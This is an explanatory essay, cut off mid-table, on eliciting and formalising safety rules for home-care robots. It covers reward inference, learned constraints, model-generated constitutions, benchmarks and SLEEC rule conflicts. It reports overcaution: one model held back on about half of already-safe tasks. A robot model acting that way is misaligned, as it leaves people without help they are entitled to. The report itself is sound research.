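Engineers often forget something when they write a robot's reward themselves. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. The designer chose that reward with certain settings in mind, so it is good evidence only of what the designer wants in those settings.

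In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but she does not think of lava. Suppose her reward is −1 for each step on dirt and −3 for each step on grass, with nothing for lava. The training map offers two routes, one with six steps on dirt and one with three on dirt and two on grass. Their total rewards are −6 and −9, so the robot takes the dirt route.

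The robot then considers what Alice might really want. For each candidate set of weights w,

P(w | stated reward, training map) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand. The list φ counts the steps on dirt, grass and lava that the stated reward produces in training, here (6, 0, 0), and w·φ is the reward that route would earn under w. β is how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Z(w) corrects for weights that make every route look good. In the simpler of two versions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, Z(w) is calculated by summing exp(w·φ) over all possible training routes and raising the total to the power β.

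With β = 1 and dirt fixed at −1, the factor exp(β w·φ) / Z(w) comes out as follows:

| Grass weight | Lava weight | Support from the stated reward |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | +2 | 0.95 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| −3 | −5 | 0.95 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.007 |

The robot can almost rule out that Alice likes grass. About lava it knows no more than before, because no training route crossed any.

Now the robot meets a map with a short route (four steps on dirt and two on lava) and a long one (ten steps on dirt). If the three lava weights are equally plausible, the totals are:

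| Lava weight | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | −10 |
| 0, as Alice wrote | −4 | −10 |
| −5 | −14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −14 | −10 |

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a robot walks into lava if it takes Alice's instructions literally, and also if it picks the route that scores best on average across the goals she might have meant. They instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case across those goals, which is the longer one around the lava.

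Each route's worst case depends on which number of lava steps counts as zero. If the engineers had recorded lava as the number of steps above or below two, the short route would total −4 whatever the lava weight, while the long route could total −14, so the cautious robot would cross the lava. Measuring each route against the average behaviour in training avoids this problem and worked best in the researchers' trials.

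The approach was tested only in simulation, on grid maps where 5% of the test squares were lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each kind of ground. In a harder version, it had no lava indicator and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It still mostly avoided lava if the reward used those numbers directly, but did worse if software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because a lava square labelled "target" no longer looked new.

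A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. In the woman's flat, it might stay away from her new walking frame when she needs it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem.

### Rules with blanks to fill

A rule that one thing must happen before another is awkward to express as a weighted sum of features. Temporal logic can express it, as well as rules that something must always hold or must happen within ten seconds. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), people either write these rules or have software learn them from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour. Researchers were already learning such rules from demonstrations in 2018.

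One common method, which *Video2STL* (2026) applies to robot locomotion, starts from a rule with blanks. For example, the rule might be "the hand always stays at least *c* centimetres from the person's face", and in three recordings the carer's hand might come no closer than 22, 18 and 25 centimetres. Software computes each recording's *robustness*, the margin by which it obeys the rule, which is negative if it breaks the rule. With *c* = 15, the values are 7, 3 and 10. With *c* = 20, they are 2, −2 and 5, so the second recording breaks the rule. The largest *c* that fits all three recordings is 18.

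But a limit of 5 centimetres fits as well, and so does 0. Choosing 18 means guessing that the carer came as close as anyone should. A single bad example, such as a recording in which the woman flinched at 12 centimetres, would place the limit between 12 and 18. No number of recordings will produce a rule about the temperature of her tea unless someone supplies a template that mentions it.

### Experts stay out of trouble

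*Inverse constraint learning* infers constraints from the shortcuts that an expert could take but never does. If a driver always goes around part of a forest even though the straight route is shorter, something there is probably forbidden.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, software that learns a constraint from safe demonstrations rules out every state from which a crash has become inevitable, a larger region than the obstacles themselves. A car two metres from a tree at full speed has not hit anything yet, but a competent driver is never there, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish that state from a crash. In simulations with about 200 demonstrations, the learned region was larger for a sluggish vehicle than for an agile one steering round the same obstacle.

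The learned region depends on the vehicle's brakes and steering as well as on the requirement "do not hit the tree". If engineers copy that region to a more agile machine, the machine will avoid places where it would be safe. Similarly, the home-care robot's learned constraints may no longer fit if a team gives it new wheels.

Skilled demonstrators also give the robot few examples of recovering from mistakes. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a dataset of robot demonstrations. In its method, operators watched a robot and took over when failure seemed close, first moving it back to a familiar position and then finishing the step. On tasks such as hanging up a shirt and packing a takeaway box, this outperformed earlier methods while using a tenth of the data. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), people staged failures and recovered from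 them with their own hands while a camera recorded their view. This produced more than ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as controlling a robot remotely.

Software can also choose which demonstrations to request. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), an algorithm chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration based on which parts of the constraint are still uncertain. It recovered the constraint more accurately than random requests did, both in simulation and on hardware.

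A team can safely stage most of these failures, for example by spilling cold tea, but it cannot have the woman fall. Tsai and colleagues ask what protects people when the training data never included the relevant hazard or the way out of it, a problem that more demonstrations of ordinary mornings will not solve.

### Corrections and comparisons

When a person pushes the robot's arm aside or takes over its controls, software can treat the corrected movement as better than the one the robot was about to make and adjust the reward weights to match. In a *preference comparison*, the person watches two runs and picks one. A common assumption is that people pick the better run with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), where D is how much higher its reward is. When D is 2, this probability is 88%. Software then looks for the reward that best explains all the choices.

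Both methods have people react to what the robot does, including mistakes that no carer would make. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), an early study of learning safety constraints this way, proves that a finite number of directional corrections is enough, and that the method can detect when none of its candidate constraints fits. The study includes a trial in which people taught a robot arm to pour.

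Individual corrections are often unreliable. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots through about 2,000 runs of three tasks. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. People tended to step in when the robot stalled, so the absence of a correction may mean only that the robot was making progress.

In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), feedback that people volunteered was more informative about how safe they felt beside a robot than feedback the system requested, although there was less of it. A home-care robot may therefore learn less about how safe the woman feels by asking her to rate it every evening than by giving her a button to press when it startles her.

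A preference also does not show the reason behind it. Someone may prefer one way of being helped into a cardigan because it was gentler, or merely because it was quicker. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that two of the main approaches to learning constraints need somebody to separate the task from safety beforehand, but people's actual preferences do not separate them.

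Learning from corrections also requires letting the robot make mistakes. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people corrected a robot arm in their own words, and by the end the paper's new method had learned the rewards they had in mind. They watched the arm only in simulation because some of the methods compared made it move erratically.

### Judged cases

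Some situations are too rare or too delicate to demonstrate, but experts can still judge them. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built GenEth, a program that turns ethicists' verdicts on dilemmas into a general principle.

Suppose the woman refuses her medicine, and the robot can either tell the nurse or accept her decision. The ethicists first name the duties at stake, here preventing harm and respecting her wishes. For each case, they score how much better or worse telling the nurse satisfies each duty than accepting does. With invented scores, three cases might look like this:

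| Refused medicine | Preventing harm | Respecting her wishes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | +1 | −2 | Accept |
| Heart tablet | +3 | −2 | Tell the nurse |
| Antibiotic | +2 | −2 | Tell the nurse |

The program starts with a principle that covers every case, such as "always tell the nurse", and adds conditions until the principle no longer covers cases with the opposite verdict. If the conditions exclude a case that the principle should cover, the program adds an alternative clause for that case. In this example, it could produce "tell the nurse if doing so prevents harm by at least 2". Without the antibiotic case, a threshold of 3 would have fitted equally well.

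The learned principles agree with every verdict, so they are complete relative to the list of cases. They don't cover duties that the ethicists did not name, such as keeping her medical affairs from her visiting neighbour. The robot also needs some way to know that this tablet is a +3. In the Andersons' own evaluation, five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, agreed with the principles on about 88% of test questions.

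People can also judge physical behaviour that nobody has put into words. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch simulated flights of a small drone and stop each one as soon as it looked unsafe. The simplest version of their method records the drone's state when each flight was stopped and measures the distance from each of these states to the nearest other one. With 25 stopped flights and a permitted miss rate of 10%, it uses the 24th smallest distance as a threshold. The drone then gives a warning whenever it comes within that distance of any of the recorded states.

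The warning system catches at least 90% of future failures on average, if they resemble the ones the person saw. In a simulated room where 52% of flights hit an obstacle, switching to a known safe route after a warning reduced collisions to 14%. Forbidding the suspect region reduced them only to 32%, because the drone then took new paths and hit the corners of obstacles. When Feldman and colleagues left one kind of collision out of the training flights, the system missed more failures as that kind became more common.

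For a test on a real drone, one of the researchers reviewed 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 of them, for example when the drone flew through a ladder instead of around it. In 30 real flights, the modified drone avoided some of this behaviour. It had learned one person's idea of a safe distance from a ladder, and someone nervous around drones would probably have stopped more flights.

### Habits, reasons and inspection

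A carer may always approach the woman from the left because her hearing is better on that side, or because the wardrobe blocks the right. The recordings look the same either way, but only the first reason should become a requirement. Equipment creates habits too. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), experts used a joystick that could control only some movements at a time, so their demonstrations were jerky and segmented. The robot learned from these what counts as progress and was then free to find shorter paths. This works well when the joystick caused the inefficiency, but the same freedom might lead a robot to drop the carer's detour round the chair, which also looks inefficient.

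An interview can uncover why a carer acts as she does, as well as falls from years ago and things she was ready to do but didn't need to. Demonstrations record distances, forces and timing that she could not state, and precautions she no longer notices taking. Neither is likely to reveal a danger she has never met or imagined.

The results also differ in how far somebody else can check them:

| Result | What a reviewer can check |
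|---|---|
| Interview notes | The carer's reasons, but not whether she acts on them |
| GenEth principle | Each condition, and the cases that led to it |
| Temporal rule | The wording and the numbers |
| Reward weights | Which features count for more, though the resulting behaviour may still surprise |
| Warning region | Which stopped run a warning resembles, but not what was wrong with that run |
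| Neural network trained on recordings | Mainly how it behaves in tests |

The team can check a readable result with the expert. An engineer can tell the carer that her hand never came closer than 18 centimetres to the woman's face and ask whether 10 would be all right. She may say that 10 is fine and that the arm of the chair was in her way.

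## Using language and vision models to supply unstated safety rules

Recordings of the carer at work will not teach a robot to keep peanuts away from a visitor with a nut allergy unless such a visitor appears in them. The rule appears many times in a language model's training text. A *vision-language model* also accepts images, so it can connect the rule to a bowl of peanuts on the table. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *semantic safety* for common-sense constraints like this one, which are too numerous to list. Its other examples include not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not pointing a knife at anyone.

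A team can use a language or vision model during design to find hazards or draft general rules, or run it on the robot to derive rules from camera images.

### Listing hazards and preparing interviews

Models seem well suited to the repetitive part of hazard analysis. A language model could draft every row of a HAZOP table like Guiochet's in an afternoon, but someone would still have to check the rows.

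*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a test set for robot safety. GPT-5.6 wrote scenes in which a robot faces a risk, along with the right response to each. A video generator produced the pictures, and GPT-5.6 discarded examples the pictures did not support. Five robotics researchers reviewed the remaining 1,697 examples, and GPT-6 Astra checked them separately. Both accepted 91% on first review. After reviewing the rest again, the researchers corrected 71 and removed 65.

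About 8% of the examples needed correcting or removing, a fairly low error rate. But the reviewers judged only what the model had written. Nobody drew up an independent list of hazards, so the study didn't measure how many the model missed.

For a proper comparison, researchers would give a model and a human team the same description of a robot, then count the hazards that each found, missed and invented. Guiochet's walking frame would be a convenient test case, but its list of hazards has been public since 2016, so it may be in the model's training data.

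Cui and colleagues' results also do not show how well a model would interview a carer. A model could ask follow-up questions at any hour and notice when she gives a judgment without naming the cue behind it. But a model trained on first-aid manuals may be especially likely to ask her whether she checks the pupils, and then to record the manual's answer as hers. Until someone has measured this, a team should keep the transcripts and have a person repeat some of the interviews.

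### From photographs to a constitution

A robot *constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers place in front of each question they put to a model. Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, generated such lists from pictures:

1. They took ordinary photographs of homes and offices from cameras on robots and on people's heads.
2. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change.
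3. The model invented a role for the robot and wrote instructions with good, neutral and bad consequences, as well as rules against the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw on a table led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. In the most successful way of combining the rules, a model went through a long list of them and kept a rule only if it added something and did not conflict with the others.

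The robot's invented role matters because a demolition robot may have good reason to pick up a chainsaw, while a robot butler clearing the dining table does not.

The researchers then had a model revise the rules. It invented a situation in which following a rule would turn out badly, amended the rule to allow for that situation, and repeated the process. For example, under Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, a robot may not injure a human being. A robot that followed this law strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the model amended it to require the robot to minimise harm instead.

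Sermanet and colleagues also turned reports from about 100 American emergency departments into questions. In one question, a school custodian who has just mopped the hallway can either put out warning signs or leave. Such reports could also be a source of rules, but the robot constitutions in these tests came only from pictures.

To score a constitution, the researchers showed a model a scene and an instruction and asked whether the instruction violated the rules. They counted how often the answer matched people's votes on whether the instruction was undesirable. They then repeated the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to obey its constitution strictly. This shows how much of the result depends on the rules and how much on the model's own judgment. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

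| Rules | Agreement, normal | Agreement, good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Nine rules written by Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| Two human-written lines about a good person, amended once by a model | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues' headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two numbers in the last row. Most of the generated rules' lead comes from the reversed test. In normal use, they score only 2.6 percentage points higher than Asimov's laws and 4.1 points higher than no rules. The second comparison is not quite fair because, without a constitution, the model had to judge whether an instruction was "undesirable", which is a vaguer question.

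The gain was larger on the injury questions, where six generated rules raised agreement from 89.7% to 94.7%. However, people had labelled only 163 of those instructions, so the difference is about eight answers.

Amendments did not always help. Five rounds raised the normal score of one 32-rule constitution from 79.1% to 86.7%, but ten rounds lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 85.1% to 81.5%. Amendments also made the rules much longer. The 128-rule constitution grew from 12,520 characters to about 298,000, the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues value constitutions because people can read and edit them, and they want people to review each one carefully before use. A care team might do this for 12,000 characters, but probably not for 298,000. A 32-rule constitution of about 12,000 characters averaged 82.3% across the two tests, so the extra length brought little benefit.

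The rules still need interpretation, whether they are short or long. In a live demonstration, a model flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution protected fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. One of the generated rules requires robots to avoid causing people distress, which could be a reason not to wake the woman for her medicine.

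### How newer models do

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the test. One scene comes from a real report of a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, which could easily happen in the woman's flat. Given four possible injuries, the best models of September 2025 picked the likely one 92.3% of the time on average. Top models scored lower, at 74%, when judging whether a proposed action would reduce the danger. With videos instead of text, GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks dropped by 40 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27.

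The models were also poor at applying a robot's own limits. For example, the researchers told them that the robot could not lift more than 20 kilograms and asked them to point to objects it could safely lift. Across such tasks, the models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They all improved with more time to reason.

In November 2026, Cui and colleagues tested sixteen models against a stricter standard, which required a model to choose the right kind of response (such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or adding precautions), identify the danger and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, meeting all three requirements for 56.1% of single pictures and 61.5% of sequences. It chose the right kind of response about 72% of the time. Three other experts labelled a sample without seeing the reference answers, and their majority vote matched those answers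 for 94.0% of pictures and 91.7% of sequences, so ambiguous questions cannot explain most of the model's errors.

On single pictures, Opus 5.5 never complied with a harmful request, and it went ahead without a necessary safeguard in only 4.6% of cases. But it held back on 49.2% of the tasks that were already safe. A home-care robot with these error rates would rarely scald the woman, but it would question, restrict or refuse about half of her harmless requests, which might lead her to look for a way to switch the checks off.

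The scores also overstate how much information the models get from the pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on single pictures and 32.3% when given the instruction without the picture. In a real flat, "bring me the cup" is worded the same whether the cup is empty or full of boiling water, so the instruction alone does not reveal the hazard.

Google DeepMind released new robot models in July 2026. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the reasoning model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) also announced a test of whether a model rejects unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain. However, Google DeepMind's official description of the reasoning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses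 such as healthcare, which would presumably include a robot bringing an older woman her medicine.

### Rules for the scene in view

A constitution applies everywhere, but many safety rules depend on what the robot is holding and what is nearby. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) describes an early *semantic safety filter*, which turns the meaning of a scene into limits on movement. Tsai and colleagues recount that it restricted a robot arm differently when the arm carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge. For instance, water calls for more care near a laptop. In a kitchen, the same approach stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

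CORE, short for "Contextual Safety Reasoning and Enforcement", does something similar for robots that move around. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, give it only general guidance, with no map and no list of hazards. Suppose the robot comes to a wet-floor sign:

1. A vision-language model writes down which regions are safe and unsafe, using four spatial terms: ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. Here it might mark ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet_floor_sign) as unsafe.
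2. Image software finds the floor and the sign in the picture and marks a margin around the sign.
3. Depth measurements transfer these regions to a floor plan of 20-centimetre squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of the observations of it were safe.
4. A filter changes the robot's intended velocity as little as possible while limiting how fast it may approach the unsafe region.

If h is the distance to the boundary in metres, the limit in the researchers' set-up is

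approach speed ≤ 0.25 h metres per second

The robot may approach the boundary at up to 50 centimetres per second when it is two metres away, and at up to 5 centimetres per second when it is 20 centimetres away. In the idealised equations, it never crosses the boundary.

Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the robot's ordinary controller steered it somewhere it should not go, such as through a line of traffic cones. In the other half, the intended route was safe, so the correct result was for the filter to let the robot pass.

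| Source of the rules | Success on unsafe routes | Success on safe routes |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |
| A language model, before the robot saw the place | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Correct rules supplied by the researchers | 96.6% | 100% |

The second and third rows are the strongest evidence for deriving rules on the spot. Rules written in advance were too generic to be much use, while CORE did nearly as well as a robot with the correct rules. But the researchers designed the unsafe routes around dangerous objects, symbolic barriers and unsuitable ground, all of which the four spatial terms describe well.

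The 30 trials with a real four-legged robot mentioned earlier also tested CORE, which succeeded in 26. Two of the four failures were on unsafe routes. In one failure, the model was too strict and blocked a safe route. The other three came from missed objects or misplaced boundaries.

The vision-language model was also slow. It took about four seconds per picture, in which time a robot moving at half a metre per second travels two metres. In some of the failed simulations, the model identified the hazard correctly, but too late. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that CORE should keep at least 90% of journeys safe, but this figure depends on a detection rate they measured on 100 images from their own test environments. The rate may be lower in a flat full of mirrors and trailing cables.

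LIMP, a system that Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes, starts from a spoken or written instruction. Suppose the woman says, "Bring the red book on the table to the sofa, but stay out of the bedroom." LIMP's job is to turn this into requirements about order and place:

- The robot must pick up the book and later put it down at the sofa.
- The robot must never enter the bedroom on the way.
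- "The red book on the table" means this particular object, and "the bedroom" means this part of the map.

The first two are temporal requirements, which software can express in temporal logic, and the third ties the words to the robot's map. A planner then looks for movements that satisfy all three. Someone can inspect the robot's interpretation and notice if it has chosen the wrong book. But LIMP formalises only what the woman said, so if she forgets to mention the bedroom, that requirement has to come from somewhere else.

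### When the danger lies between two objects

The lamp whose cord runs through a pitcher's handle is difficult for all of these methods. CORE's vocabulary, for example, has no term for "attached to". Even a model that recognises every object in the picture will classify the move as safe if it does not detect how two of them are connected.

*SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models miss simpler relations. In 248 simulated household tasks, the danger came from one object supporting, containing or being close to another. For example, moving a box is dangerous if something heavy stands on it, so the robot should first take the heavy object off. GPT-5.4 completed 73% of these tasks but only 40% safely, so nearly half of its apparent successes broke a safety condition. On tasks without such relations, the figures were 93% and 65%. The seven models tested completed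 between 16% and 40% of the relational tasks safely. Newer models may well do better, but checking only whether the task was finished would have missed most of these failures.

Tsai and colleagues propose testing the robot on pairs of lamp scenes. The request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same, and only the cord changes. If the robot moves the lamp in the same way both times, it has not taken the cord into account.

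Some dangers do not appear in the camera image. In another of their examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later it has to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, so a model that judges only the current scene would not flag a danger. The robot should therefore keep treating the cloth as dirty until it has checked that cloth.

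### Whether a team still needs to ask people

Models have arguably already solved much of the problem that made robot specifications look hopeless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's box-carrying robot lacked the common sense to go round a vase. Now a freely available model, about the largest that many robots can run on board, recognises that a row of cones means "keep out". With no constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 83.6% of questions, and the best current models rarely approve anything harmful. Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RobotAgentBench*, found that controllers trained to move a robot struggled to work out what a household situation required, but adding an AI agent to plan for them helped substantially. A team that writes its specification without using these models will probably miss hazards that any of them would have named.

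The model can also be combined with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes safety reasoning as one layer of protection, with conventional systems such as collision avoidance underneath. If the model misses a hazard, another layer may still prevent the harm.

The claim that teams no longer need to ask anyone about safety rules is much weaker. One difficulty is whose norms the models reflect. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend a single constitution for everyone, because rules have to fit different laws and cultures. Their injury reports come from American emergency departments, which record scalds and broken wrists but not indignities, such as a helper leaving a woman in her underwear while looking for a cardigan. The reviewers of *EmbodiSafety* were robotics experts, and a panel of home carers might have called some of the "safe" tasks rude or frightening.

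Agreement with annotators is also an imperfect measure of safety. If a robot made 200 decisions a day and annotators agreed with 95% of them, they would disagree with ten a day. The percentage would not show whether those disagreements concerned something trivial, like a teaspoon, or something serious, like a broken hip. Jindal and colleagues dropped questions on which their raters disagreed too much. This makes the scoring cleaner, but it removes cases like those where one carer would call an ambulance and another would not.

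Annotators can also agree on the wrong answer. If most people would help a fallen woman straight to her feet, a model that learned to do the same would score well, even though an experienced carer would strongly object. Current models may avoid this mistake because first-aid manuals advise against it, but a high score would not prove that they do.

Other facts are not general knowledge. A model could suggest that older people sometimes cancel an alarm out of embarrassment, but only someone who knows this woman can say that she always does. The robot could ask her directly, which might replace some of the interviews engineers now hold in advance. But this would still be elicitation, and she might tell the robot she is fine and would like to be pulled up.

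A team can save the carer's time by having a model draft the hazards and rules before the interview. She can then spend the hour correcting the draft and describing what is different about this flat. Ideally, she describes a real fall before she sees the draft, because otherwise she may simply agree with it.

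## Writing requirements as rules and checking them for conflicts and gaps

After the interviews, the home-care team may have several pages of statements such as "get help quickly if there is smoke" and "don't call anyone if she says no". Each sounds sensible on its own, but the two conflict if the woman falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. Software can search for such conflicts once people have rewritten the statements as rules with a fixed meaning.

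Rewriting requirements as rules is useful in itself because it exposes decisions that nobody has made. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, rewrote 146 requirements, all from a hazard analysis, for a robot that helps people dress. One required corrective action "in a timely manner". The researchers needed a number, so they consulted an expert on the robot, and "timely" became 30 seconds. Detecting possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9, which allows the robot to miss one in ten. Many readers who would have accepted the original wording might object to that number.

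The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the expert. The researchers split some requirements and merged others that turned out to be the same, which left 117. But merging can lose information. For example, one requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while talking, and another was that it stop talking when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, which covers stopping but not listening.

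### One requirement in five notations

Suppose the robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Here is that requirement in five notations:

| Notation | The smoke requirement |
|---|---|
| Structured English (FRET) | Upon smoke_alarm Robot shall within 120 seconds satisfy help_called |
| Mission pattern | Reaction: smoke_alarm leads to help_called |
| Temporal logic | G (smoke_alarm → F[0,120] help_called) |
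| Rulebook | Penalty: the number of seconds by which the call is late. Rank: above "respect a refusal" |
| SLEEC rule | when SmokeAlarm then CallHelp within 2 minutes |

In the temporal formula, G means "always" and F[0,120] means "at some point in the next 120 seconds". If help_called is true only at the moment of a call, the formula oddly requires the robot to keep calling during a ten-minute alarm, because every moment at which the alarm is sounding must be followed by a call within two minutes.

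FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, avoids this. The user fills in fields for the condition, the component, the timing and the response, and the software generates the logic. It translates "upon" as the moment the alarm starts, and adds a clause for an alarm that is already sounding when the robot is switched on. According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), FRET also has a simulator and explanatory diagrams, so people can check whether a sentence means what they intended. They still have to be careful with words like "immediately", which in FRET means "in the same step of the model", because a real arm takes time to stop.

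A *mission pattern* is a template for a recurring problem, such as visiting places in order or reacting to an event. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), by Claudio Menghi and colleagues, provides templates in temporal logics that don't measure elapsed time. The basic reaction template therefore requires only that the call come eventually, so a call next week would satisfy it. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) still uses 22 of these patterns to help software translate instructions into logic, with a separate translator for formulas that fit no pattern.

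*Rulebooks* come from work on self-driving cars. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a rule as a measure of how badly an outcome violates it, and order the rules by priority. A robot that cannot obey every rule can then look for the least bad outcome. The other four notations only distinguish obeying a requirement from breaking it.

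### From a principle to a rule

*Normative requirements* come from social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural (SLEEC) norms. The SLEEC language is intended for lawyers, ethicists and doctors as well as engineers. Each rule names an *event* that triggers it and a response, often with a time limit. A rule may also have *defeaters*, "unless" clauses that switch it off or replace its response. The conditions in these clauses refer to *measures*, which are facts the robot can look up when it needs them, such as whether the user is busy.

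Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate the process with ALMI, a prototype care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It can help someone cook pasta, and it can call for support after a fall or a fire. One of its rules developed as follows:

1. **Principle.** The robot should respect the user's autonomy, which does not yet tell an engineer what to build.
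2. **Proxy.** The team chooses something concrete to stand for the principle, in this case getting the user's assent before calling for support.
3. **Capability.** Speech recognition lets the robot find out whether the user assents, so the team defines a measure called humanAssents.
4. **Rule.** The rule about falls gets a defeater for a user who does not assent.

The second step narrows the principle considerably. A woman who refuses an ambulance may still want her daughter, but a yes-or-no measure of assent can't record that.

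The ALMI example has three rules:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied: RemindLater instead |
| Smoke | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | |
| Fall | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents: no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

The meal rule has a gap. If the user is busy, the robot must issue RemindLater, but none of the three rules requires the reminder to ever arrive.

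### When no moment is left for the call

The smoke and fall rules can clash. The prohibition on calling lasts four minutes in the list of rules, but Calinescu and colleagues give three when they discuss the clash. The calculation here uses four.

Suppose the woman falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call, and the smoke alarm goes off *s* minutes later. The fall rule forbids a call from minute 0 to minute 4. The smoke rule requires one between minute *s* and minute *s* + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if the time allowed for the call lies entirely within the prohibition:

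s + 2 ≤ 4, so s ≤ 2

If the alarm goes off at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3 but may not call until after minute 4. If the prohibition lasted three minutes, the rules would conflict only for alarms in the first minute.

If the alarm goes off at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by waiting just over a minute and calling before minute 5. A checker that looks only for contradictions would accept these rules, even though the woman would be lying on the floor of a smoky flat until they allowed the robot to call.

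Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the prohibition to one minute. The rules would then clash only if s + 2 ≤ 1, which is impossible if the alarm follows the fall, so the robot always has at least a minute in which it may call.

But the shorter prohibition does not prevent a conflict if the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm goes off at minute 0 and the robot, which has until minute 2 to call, does not call at once. At minute 1.5 the woman falls and refuses help, so the robot must not call until after minute 2.5. Although the robot has broken no rule so far, it now has to break one.

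Adding "unless there is smoke" to the prohibition fixes this case, but the shorter prohibition is still needed. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define a rule's conditions as applying at the moment the rule is triggered. If there is no smoke when the woman falls, the prohibition starts and continues even if smoke appears ten seconds later. Together, the two changes cover smoke that appears before or after the fall.

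A rulebook would instead resolve the clash by ranking the rules. If the smoke rule ranks above respect for a refusal, the robot calls in time, against the woman's wishes. The ranking also settles clashes that nobody foresaw, but without alerting anyone that there was a choice to make. A strict ranking is also crude, because shortening a violation of the higher rule by one second justifies any violation of the lower one. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that a rulebook may also leave two rules incomparable. This represents disagreement between people more accurately, but it doesn't determine which rule the robot should break.

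I would use a ranking as a backup and still have people resolve every clash a checker can find. Calinescu and colleagues mention that ALMI's software gives a smoke alarm priority over the prohibition, but the written fall rule contains no such exception. Someone who reviewed only the rules would not know about this priority.

### The user who cannot assent

If the woman is unconscious after her fall, she cannot assent when she most needs help. This makes humanAssents false, so the fall rule forbids the robot from calling for help for the next four minutes. After that, the rule permits a call but does not require one.

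Calinescu and colleagues therefore add a measure called userResponsive. The robot might ask "Are you okay?" and check for a response. With this measure and the shorter prohibition, the fall rule changes as follows:

| State of the user | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
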